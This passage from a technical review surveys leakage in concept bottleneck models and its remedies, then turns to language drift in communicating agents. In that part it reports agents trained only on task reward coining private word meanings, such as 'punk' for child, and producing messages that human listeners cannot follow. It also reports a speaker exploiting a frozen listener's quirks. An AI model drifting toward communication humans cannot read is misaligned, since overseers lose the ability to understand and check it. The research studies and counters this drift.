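L_int measures performance after all the variables are corrected, but users will usually correct only some of them. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues examined whether the two conditions and the added loss also make partial corrections safe.

They first proved that a correction can do unlimited harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. In a numerical example of their construction, the target is y = c + 10u, where c is a labelled concept and u an unlabelled factor, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The encoder gets c wrong 1% of the time. A free unit outputs 1 if u differs from the encoder's value for c and 0 if they are the same, so the predictor can compute u from these two values.

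When c and u are both 1 but the encoder outputs 0 for c, the free unit outputs 1. The predictor then computes u as 1 and outputs 10, which is off by 1 because the right answer is 11. If a person corrects the named variable to 1, the free unit still outputs 1, which the predictor treats as a sign that u differs from the named variable. It therefore computes u as 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10. Over all cases, correction raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 with a larger number increases the harm, and making the encoder's mistakes rarer brings sufficiency closer.

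The proof shows that the two conditions cannot serve as a guarantee, but it is a weaker objection to L_int, which would penalise this predictor heavily. Espinosa Zarlenga had also acknowledged that the conditions describe only the variables, while the effect of a correction depends on the predictor too.

Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird data, trained hybrid models on each set, and corrected the variables in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With it, full correction lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. That figure counts rises of any size, and most were slight. The worst partial correction raised the loss by 0.0054 on average. Adding a penalty on single corrections that increase the loss reduced the share of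 orders with a rise to 51.4%.

Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left more of the species unexplained, which supports the view that incompleteness is a large part of the problem. L_int also raised the mean squared concept error from 0.141 to 0.156, though the earlier comparison showed hardly any such increase.

However, correcting only some of the variables can make the output worse even when none of them leaks. In an invented example, the task is to say whether two squares have the same colour, and the variables are "left square is black" and "right square is black". The encoder sometimes mistakes a picture for its negative and gets both variables wrong. The predictor still answers correctly, because swapping black and white in both squares doesn't change whether they match. Correcting only the left variable makes the answer wrong, and correcting the right one as well fixes it. Neither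 variable leaks, and the predictor uses both exactly as named. Verghese and colleagues similarly point out that correcting one concept without correcting others that depend on it can give the predictor a combination absent from its training data, even when the concept list is complete.

### What the free units carry

The tests of the hybrid model show that its predictor uses the named concepts much as an independent model does. They don't show what is in the 500 free units, which probably account for most of the 26-point difference in species accuracy. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the predictor relies on these units, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the values it multiplies. A more direct test would be to replace the free units with their average values and see how many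 predictions change.

The free units could also encode the named concepts a second time. When Koh and colleagues considered adding a path around the bottleneck, they warned that such duplication would prevent a person from cleanly changing one concept. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to absent because the supposed spur is an image artefact, a free unit that responds to the same artefact can still raise the grade. L_int discourages the predictor from relying on copies that disagree with the true labels, but only to the extent that such disagreements occur in training.

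Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the named variables explain only part of such a model's predictions, but argues that partial explanations are still useful and that the gain in accuracy is worth having. Many users would accept that tradeoff. Someone who has to account for an entire decision may still prefer a less accurate model with hard, independently trained variables.

Unexamined information is a particular risk when the input changes. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on bird photographs with added noise. Once every concept was corrected, plain bottleneck models were as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because their predictions no longer depended on the image. Concept embedding models did significantly worse on the noisy photographs, even with every concept corrected. A correction in these models replaces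 the vector for "no" with the vector for "yes", or the reverse, but the encoder computes both from the image, so the noise affects both.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It happens because the extra information survives correction, the same property that makes leakage benign on ordinary images. A radiologist could correct every finding on a noisy x-ray and still get an inaccurate grade from such a model.

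## Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies for drift try to keep extra information out of the named variables. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a joint model relies on that information for part of its accuracy, so a drop in accuracy can be a sign that a remedy worked.

### Stronger supervision and separate training

The simplest remedy is to raise λ, the weight on the concept loss. In theory, no finite λ rules out leakage, and Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off before reaching zero. Ragkousis and Parbhoo show that raising λ can also reduce task accuracy. They trained models on three tasks whose concepts don't fully determine the answer: naming handwritten digits from rough categories of thickness, length and slant; identifying birds from 45 of the usual 112 concepts; and predicting from 18 categories of organ failure whether an intensive-care patient would recover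 or die. The table gives task accuracy.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1% | 64.1% | 82.9% |
| Sequential | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Independent | 45.1% | 53.7% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 100 lowered task accuracy on the digits by 42 points, while concept accuracy rose from 83% to 91%. Rough shape categories cannot identify a digit 98% of the time, so most of the lost accuracy had almost certainly come from leakage. On the intensive-care data, even independent training lowered task performance by only about one point.

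The useful range of λ depends on the data. Havasi and colleagues counted how often a model got every concept right at once, which is much stricter than average concept accuracy. On the birds, with all 112 concepts, the model did so for 47.9% of photographs at λ = 0.1 but only 0.1% at λ = 0.01, although species accuracy was about 82% in both cases. Raising λ to 1 did not improve the concept predictions further and lowered species accuracy by seven points. On hospital records, where the task was to predict an early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", λ = 1 gave better concept predictions than the lower values without making the score predictions worse.

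Sequential and independent training keep the task loss away from the encoder. Zhang and colleagues regard sequential training as a compromise, while Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that it combines the drawbacks of the other two schemes. Sequential training beats independent training on all three tasks in the table, by more than 11 points on the bird task, but it allows the accidental leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found. Neither scheme helps when the labels let the encoder use the wrong part of the image, as in the bird models whose "leg colour" maps missed the leg.

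### Hard variables

Rounding removes leakage more directly but usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with a hard model. It uses the encoder's probabilities to draw 200 complete lists of yes-or-no values, gives each list to the task predictor and averages the answers. The predictor was trained only on true labels, so it could not have learned a code hidden in the probabilities.

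Drawing each concept separately can produce impossible lists, such as an animal with both fur and scales. The autoregressive version therefore draws the concepts in order, and each draw depends on the image and on the values already drawn:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1})

Once a list contains "fur", the probability of "scales" can drop to almost zero. When a person corrects a concept, the model fixes that value in every list and gives more weight to the lists in which the encoder assigns that value a higher probability. A correction can therefore change other concepts too, including those earlier in the list.

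| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the best soft model on the bird data and slightly beat it on the hospital records. Corrections improved both hard models but soon made the soft joint models worse.

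The bird comparison somewhat favours the hard models, because they had a two-layer task predictor and the soft models had a linear one. Better feature detection may also explain little of the jump in concept accuracy. Every image of a species has the same concept labels, so an encoder that identifies the species gets every concept right. The autoregressive encoder got every concept right about as often as the model got the species right, as would happen if the encoder inferred the species from the first few concepts and filled in the rest. In that case the encoder would prevent leakage but would not stop a variable from tracking the species instead of the named feature. The hospital records do not have this problem, and concept accuracy on them rose by only 2.3 points.

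The main drawback is computing time. Based on the reported training times, the autoregressive model took about five times as long to train as a soft model on the bird data and seven times as long on the hospital records.

### Extra variables for what the concepts miss

Completing the list of concepts removes much of the cause of leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo added concepts to their bird model group by group, and leakage fell as the list grew. But each new concept needs labels, and someone has to know which concepts are missing.

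A side channel of unnamed variables, like the hybrid model's free units, needs neither. Sinha and Zhang trace the idea to researchers who blamed leakage on bottlenecks too small for the information in an image. Havasi and colleagues gave their autoregressive model 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables for the birds and 20 for the hospital records, then trained it with only some of the concepts. The model was as accurate as a soft joint model with the same incomplete list of concepts.

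They also trained a small network to guess the unnamed variables from the named ones. With its guesses in place of the real values, the model predicts from the named concepts alone, so a user can choose between a more accurate prediction and a fully explained one. Comparing the two also gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

In the earlier example of eight knees, the bone spur label provided 0.189 bits about severity. If the x-ray fully determines severity, it provides 1 bit, so completeness is 0.189.

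For the hospital records, corrections in this trial worked as well as in a model trained on the full list, despite Koh and colleagues' worry about duplicated concepts. For the birds, corrections worked slightly less well when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

Other designs have done worse. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) compared a plain bottleneck model with two models that had side channels, which carry information outside the named variables. On photographs of celebrities, the side channels raised task accuracy by less than a percentage point, while concept accuracy fell from 81% to 76–77%. Adding a side channel therefore does not guarantee that the named variables will match their concepts better.

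A side channel can also make leakage scores misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues scored four designs, and one appeared almost free of leakage, with a score of 0.0017 against 0.0523 for a plain bottleneck model. Its score was low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Penalties on extra information

Almudévar and colleagues penalise leakage during training by requiring each variable to be predictable from its own label. For yes-or-no concepts, training minimises

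L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C,ⱼ + (γ/2) Σⱼ (gⱼ(x) − mⱼ)²

Here gⱼ(x) is the encoder's output for concept j, and mⱼ is a fixed target, 3 when the label is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". β and γ weight the concept loss and the new penalty. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every output.

The two-coin example shows how this differs from raising λ. Suppose the variable signals the hidden bit by lying d/2 above or below its target. The penalty is then γd²/8. A signal of this size can carry at most ½ ln(1 + d²/4) nats through the noise, so it reduces the task loss by less than d²/8. With γ above 1, the penalty always exceeds this reduction. If only λ constrains the variable, the encoder can get around the constraint by moving both values further from zero, which the fixed targets prevent.

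To test the penalty, the researchers left some known properties off the concept list. They then measured how much the variables reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the concept labels already did. The table gives this leftover information and the task accuracy for three of their five datasets: 3dshapes (rendered scenes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and the birds.

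| Model | Scenes: leftover | Scenes: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leftover | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leftover | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
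| Hard, autoregressive | 18.4% | 29.7% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |

On the rendered scenes, the strong penalty removed all the leftover information. The task was to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts barely predict, so accuracy should fall when leakage is removed, and it fell from 100% to 30%. With the weak penalty, the variables retained little information about the left-out colours, but the model still named every shape correctly. The variables must therefore have carried information about shape, which the measure did not count.

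For the last row, the researchers measured leakage in the encoder's output before rounding, which the task predictor never receives, so the row doesn't show that hard variables leak as much as soft ones. The accuracy of 29.7% shows that the rounding worked.

The penalty did much less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong version removed only about a twentieth of the leftover information. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder's capacity limits the method, and an encoder that cannot detect whether a concept is present also cannot reach the target. On the bird dataset, the strong penalty lowered species accuracy by four points and concept accuracy by half a point. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results when the researchers corrected only some of the concepts, except on a set of animal photographs, where all the methods did about equally well.

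Choosing γ is difficult because there is no way to measure leftover information about unlabelled properties. The researchers suggest substitute measures that need only the variables and their labels. The penalty also doesn't stop a "leg colour" variable from tracking plumage. If all birds of a species share one label, the penalty may even encourage this, since a variable that follows the species is perfectly predictable from the label.

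Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that the variables carry about the input, I(X; Ĉ), not only the part the labels leave unexplained. A variable needs some information about the input to represent a property, so this penalty also works against the concept loss. For a soft joint model on the bird data, the penalty raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. An impurity score, which measures how much more the variables reveal about each other's concepts than the labels do, fell from 4.7 to 2.0. On a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on animal photographs were mixed, and several models lost a little accuracy on both the concepts and the task.

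Compression probably does not explain these gains, because the researchers estimated that plain bottleneck models retained less information about the input than the penalised ones. They suggest that plain models compress indiscriminately and lose useful information. Tests with six values of the penalty weight were inconclusive.

Moreau and colleagues penalise the concepts-task leakage score. They estimate the information each variable carries about the task with smooth density curves, so that training can adjust it, and square its difference from the information in the label. The penalty therefore grows when a variable carries too little or too much information about the task. They report that this method gave the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among those they compared. But lost and leaked information can cancel out in the penalty, as in the score.

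### Confining leakage to a few branches

Ragkousis and Parbhoo permit some leakage but restrict where it can occur. Their task predictor consists of the decision trees they also use to measure leakage. The first tree uses hard concept values. A second tree can use the encoder's probabilities only where a branch of the first tree ends without determining the answer, and only for the concepts already on that branch.

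For example, the first tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by checking whether the encoder gave "solid breast pattern" a probability above 70%. A user can accept that step or keep the first tree's answer.

On a small task with the digits 6, 8 and 9, only three of the 15 branches gained extra splits. The leakiest split provided 0.23 bits and raised accuracy on its branch from 45% to 58%. With a jointly trained encoder, that branch reached 81% accuracy and its leaky split provided 0.97 bits.

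The restriction lowers accuracy. On the birds, the model identified 47.4% of species, compared with 55.6% for a single tree that could use probabilities anywhere. Large datasets also produce trees too big to read whole, although a person can still read one branch at a time.

### Showing what a variable means

Hardly any of these remedies show which part of the image an encoder uses. Colamonaco and colleagues try to show this with prototypes. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts. For each part, the encoder finds the most similar prototype, a picture with a list of concepts. The part gets those concepts as hard values, which the task predictor takes as input.

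A person can check, for instance, whether every prototype picture listed under "blond hair" shows blond hair. To keep the pictures accurate, the system computes each prototype's internal code from its picture, so the code cannot contain anything the picture lacks. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part.

In one test, the researchers trained the model on digits with some wrong concept labels, which produced some wrongly labelled prototypes. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The model had nearly the same accuracy as a plain bottleneck model on the digits and the birds, but on celebrity photographs its accuracy was about three points lower for concepts and one point lower for the task.

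For the bird data, however, the researchers skipped segmentation and treated the whole photograph as one part. Each prototype is then an entire bird with a list of features, so it cannot show whether the label "grey legs" depends on the legs in the photograph. The method is therefore untested on the problem for which the bird data are best known. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people more to check, and the main experiments did not measure how reliably people notice a wrong prototype.

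A task predictor that misuses accurate concepts needs a different remedy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* lets designers specify which concepts may influence which outputs, so the predictor cannot use a concept for an output it should not affect. The paper reports that this reduces leakage. This method requires someone to know the right connections beforehand.

### Labels from foundation models

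All these remedies depend on concept labels, which are expensive to collect from people. Many recent models get them from foundation models, large pretrained models that can predict whether a description fits an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concepts labeled this way keep their meaning. It takes its concept names from existing human annotations and covers three tasks: finding a red pill-shaped object in rendered scenes, classifying celebrities as male or female, and identifying birds.

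Agreement with the human labels varied widely. On the birds, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were also in the human labels, and it found 90% of the concepts in those labels. On the faces, the best model, LLaVA, scored 69% and 67% on the same two measures. On the rendered scenes, no model scored above 32% on the first measure, perhaps because the images look unlike anything in the models' training data.

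To measure leakage, the researchers ordered the concepts from least to most correlated with the task. They trained linear classifiers on the first concept, then the first two, and so on, once with the true labels and once with the model's variables. Whenever the variables predicted the task better, the gap counted as leakage:

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(F_ℓ(ĉ) − F_ℓ(c), 0)

F_ℓ is the F1 score from the first ℓ concepts, k is the number of concepts, and Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1. The table also gives a score for how well the variables match the human labels. The paper calls this score an AUC, but values such as 0.25 would normally mean predictions much worse than guessing, so it is safer to use the score only to rank the models.

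| Source of labels | Scenes: match | Scenes: LEAK | Faces: match | Faces: LEAK | Birds: match | Birds: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, no trained encoder | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, trained encoder | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

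In these tests, replacing human annotators usually did not preserve the variables' meaning. On the faces, every other model classified at least as well as the human-labelled one, but its variables matched the concepts less well and leaked more. The human-labelled model leaked too, mostly through "big lips" and "bald". Only Grounding DINO on the birds came close to human labels, and its own labels had been good there.

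The low leakage scores on the birds are weak evidence that the variables kept their meanings. The 112 true labels determine the species, so the variables can hardly predict it better than the labels do, however poorly they match their names. The CLIP model with a trained encoder identified species almost as well as the human-labelled model (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69), though its variables matched their names far less well. Grounding DINO's low score on the rendered scenes is also weak evidence, because the model barely learned the task.

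The labelling models in this study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably agree with people more often. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how reliable each machine-made label is and account for that in training. But the encoder could leak information even with perfect labels.

Some methods also let a language model write the list of concepts, which can have as many as ten thousand entries for the bird dataset. Debole and colleagues suspect that such lists raise accuracy partly because many variables together retain information about the task, even if the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues found that random concepts also raised accuracy.

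Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) use captions instead of a list in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. One model writes a caption for the image, and a classifier predicts from the caption alone. They call this design leakage-free by construction. It prevents the classifier from using hidden differences in probability, but the choice of words could still carry unnoticed information, for example if the captions used "perched" more often for one species than for another.

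### Concept layers in language models

Several projects have combined concept bottlenecks with large language models. *Chat-CBM* (2025) classifies images by putting the concepts whose values exceed 0.5 into words and giving them to a language model that stays fixed during training. It trains its concept encoder independently to limit leakage.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that generates text from a layer of named concepts and a second, unnamed layer. During training, a linear classifier learns to predict the concepts from the unnamed layer, while that layer learns to make the predictions fail. This should stop the unnamed layer from duplicating the concepts, although a nonlinear classifier might still be able to predict them from it.

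The largest example is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer adds up its contributions just before the model chooses a word, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed. A remainder outside the named concepts also affects the choice. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

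Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improved with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed information more cleanly, relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder, and had concept representations closer to their labels. The results are encouraging, but they do not show how much a concept's value reveals beyond its label. Concept accuracy is also measured as agreement with a machine annotator, so any mistakes the annotator makes are counted as correct.

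Leakage scores like those used for image classifiers do not appear to be available for any of these three systems. The nearest evidence comes from Moreau and colleagues, who measured leakage in a much smaller model that categorizes news items.

### The remedies compared

Much of the evidence comes from toy problems and bird photographs. The only evidence that a penalty can remove leftover information completely comes from synthetic scenes, and the reported gains from editing prototypes come from digits and rendered objects. The hospital and intensive-care data are more realistic, but researchers calculated the concepts from patient records instead of asking clinicians to label them.

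| Remedy | Target | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher λ | Leakage | Digits, birds and intensive care (Ragkousis and Parbhoo) | From 1 to 42 points of accuracy, depending on the task |
| Sequential or independent training | Leakage that the task loss rewards | The same three tasks | Accuracy; sequential training can still leak |
| Hard autoregressive variables | Leakage | Birds and hospital records (Havasi and colleagues) | Five to seven times the training time |
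| Side channel | Incomplete concepts | Birds and hospital records (Havasi and colleagues) | Part of the prediction has no named explanation |
| Penalty for differing from the label | Leakage | Complete on synthetic scenes, partial on photographs (Almudévar and colleagues) | Four points on birds at full strength |
| Penalty on all input information | Leakage | Bird and object photographs (Galliamov and colleagues) | Tuning; small losses on animal photographs |
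| Decision trees | Leakage, by confining it | Digits, birds and intensive care (Ragkousis and Parbhoo) | Eight points on birds |
| Prototypes | Variables that track the wrong feature | Digits and rendered objects (Colamonaco and colleagues) | Segmentation; one to three points on faces |
| Fixed connections | Misuse of accurate concepts | Reduced leakage (*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*) | Prior knowledge of the right connections |
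| Foundation-model labels | Cost of annotation | Good match only on birds (Debole and colleagues) | Less faithful concepts, often more leakage |

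## Agents that start from human language and change its meaning

Experiments with communicating agents can show meanings changing during training, while tests of finished bottleneck models cannot. Researchers take two models that already use human language, have one send messages to the other, and reward them only for success at a shared task.

This work belongs to the field of emergent communication. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) defines the field as learning to communicate by interacting with other agents on collaborative tasks. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used small models, some with fewer than three million parameters. Their effect sizes do not indicate how large the same effects would be in a current language model.

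### French to German by way of English

In the game designed by Lee and colleagues, one model translates a French sentence into English and a second translates that English into German. Both had first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks. The researchers then trained them together on captions of about 30,000 photographs, using only the French and German versions. The second model learned in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the correct German caption. The first learned by policy gradient, a kind of reinforcement learning that makes a message more likely when it earns more reward than expected. Its reward was

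R = log p_B(German caption | English message),

where p_B is the probability that the second model gives to the correct caption. Nothing in this formula requires the message to be English.

The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. A fall in the English score indicates drift.

| Training on the captions | English message | German output |
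|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with fluency reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with fluency and image rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training with the task reward alone raised the German score by eight points but cut the English score by more than half. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second model still produced the German word for "man" from this message.

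Some of the fall in BLEU reflects bad grammar and repetition, which need not change what any word means. The clearest evidence of changed meaning comes from one run, in which the models used "punk" for "child". The human English captions in the development set contained "child" 35 times, and the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of those cases. The second model correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child". No training text had used "punk" that way, so the models must have acquired the new meaning while they trained together.

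Drift contributed little to the improvement in German. When only the second model was trained, so the English could not change, the German score still rose by six of the eight points.

### Why fluent messages can still lose their meaning

The fluency reward adds a term to the first model's reward:

R = log p_B(German caption | English message) + β log p_LM(English message)

Here p_LM is the probability that a separate language model gives to the message, and β sets the weight of the added term. That term depends only on the message, so if the French sentence is about two elephants and a lion, a fluent sentence about democracy can get the same fluency reward as an accurate translation.

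Lee and colleagues measured the effect, this time on TED talks, by checking how often a word in the human translation also appeared in the message. The fluency reward mainly restored grammatical words. It raised the rate from 57% to 72% for words such as "the" and "a", and from 22% to 55% for "to". The rate barely changed for nouns, from 38% to 39%, and fell for adjectives, from 32% to 21%.

The image reward does depend on the message's content, because an image-retrieval model, trained beforehand on photographs and captions, estimates how well the message matches the photograph the caption describes. Adding this reward to the fluency reward raised the figures to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, and the researchers found no swapped words like "punk". Alone, though, the image reward hardly improved the English score. Lee and colleagues explain that BLEU mainly measures wording, and a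 message can match a picture without being well-formed English.

The combination gave the best results, but by a modest margin. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, adding the image reward raised the English score from 21.63 to 23.65. Replacing that language model with one trained on image captions helped more, raising the score to 25.05 without the image reward. Using both the caption-trained model and the image reward raised it to 26.24, close to the score before the game. A language model trained on captions has learned what they usually describe, so it probably supplies some of the same guidance as the images.

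These constraints also improved the German. The first model has a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, so the number of possible messages is enormous. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rewards help by narrowing the search.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In the paper's game, a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick that scene from the description. The speaker begins as a captioning model trained on human descriptions.

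Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency, measured by the log probability of a message under a language model that has not seen the picture. After training on the reward alone, one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Its messages had an average log probability of −442, compared with −8.6 for the original captioning model.

Semantic drift occurs when a message no longer fits the picture under the ordinary meanings of its words. One speaker, for example, used "tree" for the ground. To measure this drift, the researchers scored messages with a language model that also receives the picture, and they counted the words each message shared with human captions. The language model's score also falls when the grammar is bad, so it does not isolate meaning. Comparing it with the structural measure, which leaves out the picture, helps separate the two. Adding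 the picture raised a message's log probability by 0.9 for the original captioning model, but lowered it by 1.6 for a speaker trained on captions and the game together, with little weight on the captions.

In pragmatic drift, the listener takes a message to mean something that a person would not. This can happen even when every message is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate the drift as the success rate with the speaker's own listener minus the success rate with human listeners.

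To isolate pragmatic drift, they had the speaker choose among captions people had written for the target scene, so it could not produce ungrammatical or false descriptions. They then varied how much of the two agents they trained with the reward.

| Parts of the agents' vision and choice that the reward trained | Own listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
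| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% |

The agents got better at understanding each other while people got slightly worse at understanding the speaker. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people could only guess which one it meant, but the listener picked correctly. The agents had perhaps come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or some difference in brightness unrelated to hats.

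### Choosing from an unchanged language model

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether a speaker could learn the game without changing its language. They froze the captioning model, had it generate 20 captions of the target scene, and trained only a separate component to choose among them, a method called reranking. In the most successful version, the component favours captions that are likely under the captioning model and that would let the component's own simulated listener identify the right scene.

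The table shows success rates on pairs of similar scenes.

| Speaker | Own listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the reward | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing its language | 79% | 69% |
| Reranking with a simulated listener | 83% | 86% |

People understood nothing of the code invented from scratch, since their accuracy was no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining the captioning model on the reward made it less useful to people. Of the methods compared, only reranking with a simulated listener significantly improved on the original model.

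Reranking has two weaknesses. It fails when none of the 20 candidate messages is good, which Lazaridou and colleagues expect to be a problem for general language models that are less closely tied to the picture. It can also select for errors. The speaker that used "tree" for the ground was a reranker without the term that favours likely captions. Its captioning model had not changed, but its reranking component could still rank mistaken captions higher if the listener responded well to them.

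Freezing the listener is another option. When the researchers replaced the learning listener with a frozen one pretrained on informative human captions, the "tree" speaker's success with people rose from 81% to 86%, but the speaker trained on captions and the game together did not improve, scoring 68% instead of 71%.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) later froze the listener for the same reason, in a game where the speaker summarises a passage and the listener answers a question from the summary. A frozen listener cannot adopt new meanings, but the speaker can still learn to exploit its quirks. Even with the listener frozen, a penalty on long summaries led the speaker to drop function words, as in a telegram. A penalty on text to which the listener assigned low probability left the grammar close to the original model's.

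### Repeated imitation

A remedy called seeded iterated learning allows the language to change during the game and then tries to filter out the changes. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeat three steps:

1. Copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task with a listener.
2. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs.
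3. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, and let the listener adapt to the student.

The student keeps what it has learned from one round to the next, whereas in earlier work on the evolution of language, each new learner usually started from nothing. Restarting from the original pretrained model each round stalled progress on the task. A student with little time to imitate should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's language more easily than its oddities. After most rounds, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

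The researchers first used a simple game with an artificial language, in which each property of an object has its own word. Under ordinary training, they could track how a single word's meaning changed. For one property value, the speaker initially gave the highest probability to the correct word, number 22, but word 21 gradually gained probability and replaced it.

They then returned to the French–German game and trained the first model without policy gradients. They passed the error in the German back through the English words using an approximate gradient, much as joint training passes the task loss back to a concept encoder. The English still drifted, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

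In the table, "human text" means the first model also kept training on its original translation data, with the weight shown. The last column gives how often an image-retrieval model found the right photograph among 20 using the English message. Random guessing would find it 5% of the time.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
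| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Task and human text, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Task and human text, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Task and human text, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English score at its starting level. Training on human text with a weight of 1 did nearly as well, and its messages matched the photographs slightly better. The imitation step favours regular language, which is not always accurate, as in one message that described a woman playing "his violin".

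The incentive to drift also remained. When the imitation rounds stopped and ordinary training continued, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports weaknesses in both methods. When human text was added to training, the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and giving that text more weight only delayed the collapse. The collapse came when the task and the human text began to push the model's parameters in opposing directions, and this conflict may explain it. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but the model became worse at predicting human translations. Training the teacher on human text as well partly corrected this problem and still avoided the collapse.

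### One executor and several games

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies pairs of agents in which an instructor observes the situation and sends a message, and an executor acts on it. Its remedy for drift is to train one executor with several instructors, each of which plays a different game.

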